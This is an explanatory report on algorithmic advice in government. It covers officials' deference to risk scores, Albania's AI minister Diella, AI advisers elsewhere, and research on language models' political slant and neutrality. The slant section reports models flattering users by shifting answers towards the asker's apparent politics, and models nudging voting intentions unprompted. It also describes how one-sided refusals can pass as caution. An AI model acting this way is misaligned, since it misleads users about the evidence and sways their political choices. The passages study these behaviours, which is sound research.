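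Studies of generative AI distinguish between judging advice and acting on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis which found that people generally prefer human advice when they must decide whether to follow it, but rate human and AI advice about equally when they only evaluate it. The preference for humans also weakens when a decision has little personal relevance. If this carries over to government, officials making decisions about strangers may be more willing to use a language model's advice than the people affected would want them to be.

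Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, tested how people respond to advice about political events and about whether offenders would commit further crimes. Participants trusted algorithms quite readily compared with other sources, even when told that humans were just as good at the task. They may not have believed this, but if they did, something other than perceived accuracy must have made them favour the algorithms, possibly perceived neutrality.

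### Dutch decision-makers and a teacher's score

Automation bias is well documented among pilots and medical staff, who use reliable equipment every day. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for it in government. They asked Dutch participants to imagine sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score out of ten predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

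The scores and the written evaluations always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score had a good or mixed written evaluation, and one of her colleagues had a bad one. Automation bias would lead more people to dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
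| 904 members of the public, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The gaps in the two public samples were small enough to be due to chance, and the civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm. Most people in every group dismissed the teacher with the bad written evaluation. Together, the two public samples were large enough to detect a gap of about five percentage points, so a smaller automation bias could have gone undetected.

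The scenario was based on Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington, DC, who lost her job because of an algorithm's score even though people who knew her work thought highly of her. She was rated under IMPACT, the system that Florin raised with Porter. Her employer had made the score part of its rules for dismissing teachers. An institution that writes a score into its rules gives the algorithm practical authority whether or not individual managers find it convincing.

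The experiment also differs from the Post Office cases in who disputed the computer's output. The school board heard from a personnel officer with no apparent stake in the outcome, while the contrary evidence at the Post Office came from the person accused of theft. People may be much more willing to overrule a score when a colleague disputes it than when the person it harms does.

In their second and third experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence. For some participants, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a common Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a typical Dutch one. Moroccan-Dutch people often face negative stereotypes in the Netherlands. Among members of the public of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the low score when the teacher was named El Amrani, compared with 8.6% when the teacher had a Dutch surname.

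This result only just reached statistical significance, on a one-sided test for an effect in the predicted direction. The algorithm also did not widen the gap between El Amrani and the teacher with the Dutch surname, which was 6.7 points with consultants' scores and 1 point with the algorithm's, though that difference could easily be chance. Other research makes selective adherence more plausible. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe American experiments by Green and Chen in which people followed risk scores more closely when the scores rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

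The civil servants showed the reverse pattern. They followed the low score in 5.0% of cases when it belonged to El Amrani and 8.3% when it belonged to a teacher with a Dutch surname. They took part a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made them more alert to discrimination. In support of this, civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms were not significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants (6.9% against 8.8%).

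Other explanations are possible. The panel had links to the government, so participants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced. They were also older than the public samples, and far more of them were men. If the scandal was responsible, a well-publicised failure of one algorithm can reduce trust in others, much as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make errors. Nobody has shown how long the effect lasted.

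Stereotypes are only one kind of prior belief. The experiments did not test whether people follow advice more when it suits their party or district, and those loyalties could influence people more than a surname does.

### What legal professionals say and do

People who work with algorithms may say one thing about them and do another. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports a late 2022 survey of 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law. Participants read short profiles of real defendants from Florida and estimated how likely each was to commit another serious crime within two years. They then saw an estimate attributed to an experienced judge, an algorithm or a survey of 286 people like themselves, and could change their answer. The estimate was the same whichever source was named.

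The professionals gave the algorithm 6% more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12% more than the survey. But 79% of them gave the advice less than half the weight, whatever its source. In an earlier, similar experiment, a national sample also gave an algorithm 6% more weight than a judge. In that sample, 72% gave the advice less than half the weight, so the professionals, if anything, relied slightly more on their own judgment.

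The preference for algorithms depended on the task. When deciding whether to issue a warrant, participants relied on facial-recognition software more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. When choosing a sentence, they gave an algorithm's advice about as much weight as a judge's, but relied more on prosecutors and experienced probation officers.

Participants' written comments were often sceptical. One person objected that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but then changed their predictions to match the algorithm's exactly. Another wrote that "Algorithms are good" but gave the algorithm's forecasts no weight.

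The few who said they trusted the algorithm mostly thought it was accurate because it drew on large amounts of data. Some comments mixed accuracy with neutrality. One participant described their own first answers as entirely subjective and added, "The algorithm, I assume, is reasonably objective." The participant did not know how the algorithm worked, so this assumption is an example of the machine heuristic.

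### How often do officials override risk scores?

Real officials have caseloads, supervisors and careers to think about, and they can have information that the software lacks. Workers at American child abuse hotlines decide which reports to investigate, sometimes using a risk score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool arrived. The senior workers were also far more likely to order an investigation, even after the researchers allowed for the score and other features of the case.

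This might mean that new workers defer to the score because they have little experience to weigh against it. But they could also agree with the score because they judge cases from the same records it is based on. If the senior workers' independence comes from having worked without the tool, it will disappear from the office as they retire. If it comes from experience in general, today's new workers will eventually acquire it. Researchers would have to follow the same staff for years to find out.

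Hotline workers can also notice mistakes. When a tool displayed miscalculated scores, workers appropriately overrode it in many of those cases. This is strong evidence against blind deference, because the decisions were real and nobody had told the workers to look for errors.

American judges have shown similar independence. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. According to a 2018 study by Stevenson, as summarised by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, releases rose at first, but most of the increase disappeared within a few years. Judges also tended to accept low scores for white defendants while overriding similar scores for Black defendants. This pattern is consistent with selective adherence, although comparing court records cannot rule out other differences between the cases.

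Scores still influenced Kentucky's judges in borderline cases. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports Albright's finding that a lenient recommendation made a lenient bail decision about 50% more likely in such cases. This is compatible with Stevenson's result, because judges may follow the score only when they are undecided.

Poland's job centres are the clearest case of near-total compliance with algorithmic advice. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, they used software from 2014 to 2019 to decide what kinds of help to offer unemployed people. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8. It used the total to assign the person to one of three categories, each with a different range of help. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports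 that a question about the main obstacle to finding work allowed only 22 fixed answers. The system put 2% of people in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Accounts of the scheme mention a belief that the process was objective, but also clerks' lack of time and fear of trouble with their supervisors. The official rate may also understate how often clerks used their own judgment. They conducted the interviews, so they could have steered someone into a different category by choosing a different answer from the list, and nobody would have recorded an override.

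How often officials override an algorithm is not enough alone to judge whether they are using it well. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer 2025) explains why even a perfectly accurate algorithm can recommend the wrong jobseekers for a training programme. Suppose Anna has an 80% chance of staying unemployed and training would reduce it to 78%, while Ben has a 50% chance and training would reduce it to 30%. An algorithm that ranks people by their risk of unemployment gives the place to Anna. A caseworker who wants to get as many people as possible into work should override it and choose Ben, but one who thinks the place should go to whoever is worst off should accept the recommendation. The two caseworkers disagree about what the programme is for, and a more accurate forecast would not resolve that.

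### Following a score without believing it

Officials may follow a score because they believe it, because they have no time to check it, or because they are afraid to contradict it. The decision is the same in each case, but only the first shows that the algorithm has epistemic authority.

Officials may follow an algorithm's advice because they lack the time to override it, even if they have no opinion about the algorithm. If accepting a score takes a minute and overriding it requires a 20-minute explanation, a clerk with 40 appointments a day doesn't have time to override many. Most participants in the experiments had no such workload, which may help explain why Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants overruled the score so easily and Polish clerks hardly ever did.

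Fear of blame can lead officials to follow a score they think is wrong. Suppose a judge expects 1 unit of blame for following a score that turns out to be mistaken and 5 units for overriding one that turns out to be right. If *q* is the probability that the score is mistaken, the expected blame is *q* for following it and 5 × (1 − *q*) for overriding it. Overriding brings less expected blame only when *q* is greater than 5/6, or about 83%. A judge who cares only about avoiding blame will therefore follow the score even when 70% sure that it is wrong.

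To test whether people really assign blame so unequally, Ozer and colleagues described a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then kills a pedestrian. In different versions, the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer, both or neither. The algorithm recommended probation in some versions and prison in others.

In a sample of almost 2,800 Americans, following an algorithm's advice did not protect a judge from blame. People blamed a judge who followed the advice about 9% more than one who decided alone, and a judge who rejected it about 6% more. The difference between following and rejecting was not significant, and blame did not depend on whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm. The small increases did not reappear in a further sample. In the terms of the example, the public's penalties for wrongly following and wrongly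 rejecting a score seem roughly equal, so a judge worried only about public opinion should override any score that is more likely to be wrong than right.

Some participants thought a judge who agreed with the algorithm had failed to use their own judgment, and blamed the judge more as a result. Participants with more trust in experts blamed the judge more for disagreeing with the algorithm. An official could therefore face criticism from different people whether they agree with the algorithm or not.

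Despite these findings, officials may still have reason to fear blame. Albright suggests that Kentucky's judges expected a recommendation to reduce the blame they would face, and they might have acted on that expectation even if it was mistaken. Supervisors and lawyers may also judge officials more strictly than the public does. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to contradict an AI system that flagged a student as potentially suicidal, because of the possible liability.

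Researchers could separate these motives by varying the conditions in a real office. Officials who follow a score because they are busy should override it more often when they have fewer cases. Those who follow it out of fear should override it more often if they are promised that supervisors will not see individual overrides. Officials who believe the score is accurate would keep following it under both conditions, but should become more sceptical after seeing evidence of its errors.

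The officials in all these studies worked with scores or short recommendations. A language model could make compliance easier, because it also writes the explanation that a busy official would otherwise have to produce. An official who disagrees would have to answer its arguments as well as reject its conclusion. But written reasons give officials something to check, and an obvious mistake in them may lead officials to override advice they would have accepted as a bare number.

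Officials defer for different reasons, and those reasons affect what would make them defer less. Evidence that an AI is politically biased could weaken the deference of officials who believe it is neutral, as warnings about ChatGPT's politics weakened its influence on voters. It would have much less effect on a clerk who defers because they have 40 appointments to get through and their supervisor counts overrides.

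## What has happened where an AI was given public office?

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement. He promised that bidding for government contracts would be "100% free of corruption". Fourteen months later the government was still preparing the software for the job, and there is no good evidence that Diella has ever decided who wins a contract. The United Arab Emirates and Romania have given AI systems official roles as advisers. In surveys and experiments, people accept AI much more readily as an adviser to politicians than as a replacement for them.

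### A minister with "no cousins"

Rama's government needed a reputation for honesty. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), several former ministers were in prison or on trial, and the European Commission had repeatedly named corrupt procurement as an obstacle to Albania's joining the European Union. From Porter's account of distrusted officials, one would expect such a government to look for an impersonal way to award contracts.

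Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* quotes Rama as saying that Diella has "no personal interests" and "no cousins", because cousins are "a big issue in Albania". He is claiming that the software is impartial, which doesn't imply that it can tell a good bid from a bad one. The claim also doesn't cover the people who write its instructions, supply its data and maintain its servers, who may have relatives and interests of their own.

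Some Albanians were immediately sceptical. Tirana Times quotes one Facebook user who predicted that "Even Diella will be corrupted in Albania", and another who expected the stealing to continue with Diella taking the blame. The Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* reports a similar joke, "blame the bot", about unpopular decisions. These comments show that people who distrust a government can also distrust its software, though they are too few to show how common that view is.

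### Who held the office?

Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025) reports Rama's broadest promise, which was to entrust Diella with all decisions on public tenders. The legal position was much more modest. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), President Bajram Begaj's decree approving the cabinet gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister" and did not list Diella as a member.

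AP reported that Gazmend Bardhi, a leader of the opposition Democrats, called Diella's ministerial status unconstitutional. According to DW, Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, who can deliberate, vote and bear moral and political responsibility.

The government answered on 18 September with a three-minute speech by Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional Albanian dress, shown on two large screens in parliament. Its main argument, quoted in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025), was that the constitution refers to duties, accountability and transparency but makes no mention "of chromosomes, of flesh or blood".

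That reply did not address the reason for the rule. Parliament can question a minister and vote her out, and prosecutors can put her on trial. These measures would mean nothing to a computer program, but they could all be used against Rama, so the decree gave a reasonable answer to the question of who was accountable. However, if Rama is responsible for whatever Diella does, then Diella is a tool of the prime minister's office and politicians have not given up control of tenders. If Diella really decides tenders independently, the constitutional objection is strong. The government needed Diella to be Rama's tool for legal purposes, but needed it to be independent for its publicity.

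Diella affected politics that day without deciding anything. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had created "a second center of attention", which left the opposition debating an avatar instead of the government's programme.

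### What the software could do

Diella, which the government developed with Microsoft, began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians obtain official documents. By the time of the appointment, it had helped issue 36,600 documents, according to official figures in Dawn. This may well have reduced petty corruption, because someone who gets a certificate online doesn't have to deal with a clerk who might want a bribe. But issuing a certificate to someone who qualifies is much simpler than judging which of five companies should build a road.

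A month after the appointment, DW found that Diella was still greeting website visitors and giving simple answers, and found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, called it "just a chatbot". The government had published no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision.

Even a much better system would leave openings for corruption if it only compared bids. Suppose five firms could build a road and an official wants one of them to win. He writes the tender to require that bidders have completed three similar roads in the past two years, which only his favourite has done. The AI rejects the other four firms and correctly finds that the remaining bid meets every published condition, so its evaluation is impartial even though the official had already chosen the winner. To prevent this, the system would also have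 to check the requirements, and someone independent of the official would have to control the system.

### The investigation into Diella's developers

In December 2025 prosecutors announced the house arrest of the director and deputy director of the National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella and runs much of the state's digital infrastructure. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

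These are allegations, and as of August 2026 nobody had been indicted. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported in September that the agency was still under investigation. The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development, and nobody has produced evidence of tampering with Diella. The case matters because the agency's staff could change what Diella does. Albanians who want to know whether the software is neutral therefore have to ask whether the agency is honest, and the AI minister was supposed to make that kind of question unnecessary.

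Prosecutors also suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. If that is true, even perfectly fair scoring would have done little to help him, because he needed police protection and a safe way to appeal.

The investigation is also some evidence that Albania's conventional institutions were working. Human investigators in the country's special prosecution unit, created in 2019, brought the case against Diella's developers. A European Union assessment credited the unit with positive results against high-level corruption, according to Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which relays a *New York Times* report from January 2026.

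### From "all decisions" to human decisions

Rama continued to make large claims for some time. Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*, published no later than March 2026, quotes him saying that the government was at an advanced stage of putting the whole procurement process "into the hands of artificial intelligence", mostly without humans. He also promised that every step would be auditable.

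On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a more conventional reform, centred on a new state body called the Centralised Purchasing Operator. It will plan and run purchases for ministries and other institutions. In the speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella would collect a company's records from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders would no longer have to gather the paperwork. It would also oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, and was "being prepared" for this work.

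Checking the specifications would address the trick with the road tender, at least if the people who configure the check are honest. Collecting the records automatically could also make it harder for an official to disqualify an unwelcome bidder over a missing certificate.

Rama also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, which would soon take on some procurement processes. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* reports his assurance that losing bidders will be able to check the process by hand, page by page, and that people will still make the decisions. He hoped this would convince companies that bids had been won and lost fairly.

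It is unclear when any of this will start. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, says the target for using AI in procurement is autumn of the following year, apparently 2027. According to a 7 October 2026 headline on Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, it will begin "within autumn". The later date is more plausible, since Rama said in mid-November that building the system was only about to begin.

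| Time | Role the government described | What Diella was known to do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | All decisions on public tenders | Answer questions and help issue documents |
| By March 2026 | Procurement mostly without humans | Help people apply for services online |
| November 2026 | Support at every stage, with human decisions | Present the reform in a video message |

### Has Diella ever decided a tender?

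Diella, Albania's AI minister, had almost certainly not begun work on public tenders by November 2026. The best evidence is a speech that month in which Prime Minister Edi Rama described its work on tenders in the future tense. This is consistent with DW's findings in October 2025 and with an August 2026 IntelliNews report that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

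Koha, however, reports that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations concluded in December 2025 that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. The government had not yet built the system, so the experts may have credited Diella with the effects of earlier reforms. According to figures in Rama's speech, contracts negotiated directly without prior publication fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. The government chose these figures, and a low share of single bids doesn't rule out collusion among several bidders. But if the figures do reflect cleaner procurement, Albania achieved most of it with ordinary laws and online publication.

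Diella has given no known answer that an official could accept or reject, so nobody can ask whether officials would have accepted the opposite answer, as they can with the hospital system. It has had a title and a great deal of publicity, but no demonstrated authority over contracts.

That could change even if Diella's formal powers stay the same. A person may sign every contract and still add nothing to the decision, like most of the Polish job-centre clerks. Rama's assurance is compatible with two outcomes. If officials at the new purchasing body almost always approve Diella's ranking of bids, it will have acquired much of the power that Rama claimed for it in 2025, even though humans formally decide. If they often depart from the ranking and have to publish their reasons, it will be an adviser.

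### Advisers in the Emirates and Romania

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. It would analyse proposals and give technical advice, while ministers kept the decisions. This more limited role avoids Albania's constitutional problem, but it makes the system's influence hard to judge. The cabinet deliberates in private, so outsiders cannot compare the advice with what ministers would otherwise have done, or tell whether it regularly shapes policy or is ignored.

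Romania tried something similar in March 2023, when Prime Minister Nicolae Ciucă introduced ION as an honorary adviser to the government. ION was supposed to collect what people wrote on social media and a dedicated website and tell ministers what the public wanted. It was presented as a representative of citizens, whereas Diella's supposed advantage was independence from personal ties. ION depended heavily on Ciucă's sponsorship, and he left office that June.

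Albania has also planned AI assistants for politicians. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* describes 83 of them, each assigned to a member of parliament and due to operate by the end of 2026. They are meant to record debates, brief members on what they missed and suggest responses. Rama has called them Diella's "children" and said they would serve members of his own Socialist Party. The argument that a machine takes no side would not apply to these assistants, because they would help one party answer its opponents.

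All these systems owed their positions to a head of government. Candidates who have asked voters to give an AI a share of power have done badly. In the 2024 race for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller promised to let a customised version of ChatGPT make the decisions and received 327 votes, about 3% of the total. In Britain's general election that year, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", an avatar that discussed policy with residents, and got 179 votes. Unknown independents usually lose heavily, so these results are weak evidence of how an AI backed by a major party would do, though they suggest that novelty alone attracts few votes.

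### Adviser, partner or sole decision-maker?

People can appear much keener on AI government in a survey than they did in those elections. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about replacing some national members of parliament with an algorithm. In Europe 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were against.

But the question combined two proposals, so someone who wanted fewer politicians and had no particular opinion about algorithms could reasonably have said yes. Respondents also didn't have to consider who would program the algorithm or what would happen if it decided against them. The result is better evidence of discontent with parliaments than of a wish to be governed by algorithms.

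In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) randomly assigned 572 people to consider EU decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by the two together. Participants then judged the arrangement's legitimacy in three respects: whether citizens have a say, whether the process is sound, and whether it produces good policy.

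Participants in the experiment thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They rated politicians working with AI about the same as politicians alone on the soundness of the process and the quality of the policy, but tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. The objection to AI deciding alone was clear, but with fewer than 200 people for each arrangement, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference in ratings between politicians working with AI and politicians alone.

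*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and colleagues, 2024) reports three more recent British studies with similar results. Participants wanted AI to have some weight in public decisions, but considerably less than politicians, experts or citizens, and preferred it to advise these people rather than decide by itself. They found AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content.

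The participants thought AI could contribute more to good outcomes than to citizens' influence or a fair process. This may help reconcile the Collective Intelligence Project's favourable findings with French voters' reluctance to take an AI's advice. A person can grant a machine some epistemic authority, believing it would choose better policies, and still refuse it practical authority because she wants to choose for herself.

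Most of this research predates the everyday use of capable language models. The studies also asked people to judge imaginary arrangements in which they had nothing to lose.

Albania could provide better evidence if its procurement system goes into use, because a company that loses a contract has money at stake and a legal right to complain. Researchers could compare how often losing bidders appeal, and how often those appeals succeed, before and after Diella starts evaluating bids. A fall in appeals might mean that companies accept the results as fair, but it could also mean that they find a computer's ranking harder to dispute or that someone has threatened them, as prosecutors allege happened in 2025.

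## Can an AI be politically neutral?

A language model can give answers that people on opposite sides of an issue like about equally, but no answer is neutral by every reasonable definition. Most tests find that popular models lean left by American standards, although the lean can reverse when the person asking claims to be a conservative. The United States government nonetheless requires the language models it buys to be neutral, and federal agencies must now ask suppliers for evidence that they are.

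### Where political choices enter a language model

Developers choose the text that a language model learns from, and the model can pick up whatever opinions are common in it. They then refine the model, often by having people rate its answers and training it to produce more of the kind that raters prefer. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that both the text and the raters can be biased, often by accident but sometimes on purpose.

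The training that refines a base model seems to affect its political leanings a good deal. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulated election between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in which 18 models voted 100 times each, and 16 of them consistently chose Biden. Base models, which have not had this later training, voted for Biden less often and showed less political lean in their answers to political questions. The politics of the people who rate models' answers during training could explain the difference, but so could anything else that developers change at that stage.

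Companies also write guidelines on how their models should handle controversial subjects, including when to refuse. A model that wrote jokes about one party's leader but refused to write any about the other's would be biased, even if each refusal looked like caution.

The person asking the question also makes political choices. The council could ask which district has more untreated illness, which would favour North, or it could ask which district is further from a hospital, which would favour South. A perfectly impartial model would still help whoever worded the question.

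### What tests of political slant have found

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked users to judge whether AI models were politically slanted. They collected answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and had about 10,000 Americans compare them without knowing which model wrote each one. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, users rated the answers as more neutral, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

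People with strong views tend to see even balanced news coverage as biased against them, so complaints from Republicans alone could have reflected ordinary partisan suspicion. But that tendency does not explain why Democrats also reported a lean towards their own side.

Researchers agree much less about which models lean most. In the first round of the study, users found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Hall's later essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that, among models released by late summer 2025, users considered Elon Musk's Grok the most left-wing. But *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and found that Grok was the only one whose ordinary answers did not lean liberal overall. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post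 investigation in which Grok leaned left more often than not and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most skewed. These tests used different model versions and different questions, so a company's place in one ranking is weak evidence about its current model.

The format of a test can also create some of the slant it detects. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises a widely shared test that made models answer divisive questions in 30 words or fewer. The post found that ChatGPT usually presented both sides under more realistic conditions. The test also counted as right-wing some answers that most Republicans would reject.

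### The same question from a Democrat and a Republican

A model's answer also depends on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. They compared the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans, then repeated the questions with an opening phrase such as "As a conservative Republican".

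| Who asked | Share of questions on which models answered more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models moved from the Democratic side of the midpoint to the Republican side when a conservative asked. Part of the imbalance between the two shifts is arithmetical, since a model that starts at 75% can rise by only 25 points but can fall by 75. Even so, the size of the fall is hard to reconcile with each model having a fixed political position.

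Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models treat an unidentified questioner as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. When asked which answer the questioner would like to hear, the models picked the more Democratic option 75% of the time. When asked to describe the questioner, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of its cause. But identifying the questioner as a university researcher barely changed the answers, as this explanation would predict.

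If a chatbot adapts its answers to users' politics, a test whose questions don't reveal the asker's politics can find it left-leaning even though conservative users mostly get conservative answers. Two neighbours with different politics could each tell the same chatbot their views, ask about their local hospital, and come away believing that an impartial machine agreed with them.

A test of political slant cannot show that an answer is wrong, because when the evidence on a question favours one party, an accurate answer will look slanted towards that party. Stray and colleagues note that researchers who give models political quizzes do not generally argue that either a score of zero or the average voter's opinion is neutral.

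### Rival definitions of neutrality

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) argues that truthfulness, the simplest definition of neutrality, is not a sufficient test because a selection of true facts can still deceive people.

Stray also rejects the idea that a neutral model should never change anyone's political opinions. In the experiment by Potter and colleagues, talking with a model shifted people's voting intentions towards Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade. Developers could train a model until this effect disappeared, but it would have to withhold any fact or argument that might give someone a good reason to change their mind.

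A model could instead refuse to discuss politics. Consistent refusal treats everyone alike, but Fisher and colleagues warn that it can keep useful information from people, such as what legal rights a minority group has. Refusing also leaves existing advantages in place. If the council already plans to build in North, an adviser that won't comment helps North.

Equal treatment of mirrored questions is easier to test. A researcher asks a model for an essay in favour of a tax cut, then for one against it, and checks whether the model puts equal effort into both. This test catches a model that writes a passionate essay for one side and a list of caveats for the other. But the evidence for two opposing claims may not be equally good. If every study of travel times favoured South, two equally confident essays would give residents a false impression.

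### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes instead to ask the people who disagree. His rule, maximum equal approval, selects the answer with the most approval among those that both sides approve of equally. Suppose residents of North and South read four possible answers about where the hospital should go and say whether they approve of each.

| Answer | North | South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
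| B | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| D | 75% | 58% | 17 points |

The rule first removes any answer if another has higher approval on one side and no lower approval on the other. This eliminates C, because both districts prefer B. Economists call the remaining answers the Pareto frontier. From these, the rule picks B, which has the smallest gap between the two sides' approval rates, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

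A and B have the same average approval, so a rule that counted only the average would rank them equally. D has a higher average than either. It would please many more people in North than B does and lower approval in South by only two points, but the equality rule still favors B. Someone who cares about the total number of satisfied residents could reasonably object. Stray insists on equality because neutrality exists to keep both sides' trust, and South has less reason to trust a source that regularly pleases North more.

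### Who counts as a side?

Suppose half of South's residents live in a town and half in villages. Answer B mentions a new clinic for the town, which pleases the townspeople and annoys the villagers. The council now treats the two groups as separate sides when it compares A and B.

| Answer | North | South's town | South's villages | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 45% | 35% | 45 points |
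| B | 60% | 95% | 25% | 70 points |

Nobody has changed their mind, and South's average approval is still 40% for A and 60% for B. But A now has both the smaller gap and the higher minimum approval rate, so the rule picks A. Whoever decides how to divide the public can therefore decide which answer counts as neutral.

Stray and colleagues suggest limiting this discretion with a statistical method that groups people by their opinions and guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group above a certain size. A group needs half the population to be sure of representation if there are two sides, and a quarter if there are four. If North and South have equal populations, the villagers make up a quarter of the city, so they are guaranteed a place with four sides but not with two. Someone still has to choose the number of sides, just as Wikipedia's editors must decide which views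 are too marginal to include.

### How well does equal approval work?

Stray and colleagues tested the rule on 20 divisive American issues, such as abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, collected answers from five models, and had 7,434 people each rate four answers. They also had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write one-sided answers, and balanced ones with a short paragraph for each side. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 0.75 means a person agrees with the statement "I approve of this AI response".

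| Answer | People on the more conservative side | People on the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's ordinary answers were about as evenly received as the balanced ones but less popular with both sides, like answer C in the hospital example. The balanced answer was the most neutral by Stray's rule on 60% of the issues. On average, people rated it only 0.06 points lower than an answer that argued purely for their own side. A company might therefore be able to offer a balanced model without losing many partisan customers.

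Some participants objected strongly to the balanced answers, which the average doesn't show. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". The balanced answers always gave each side a paragraph, so these people were objecting to the inclusion of the other side's view.

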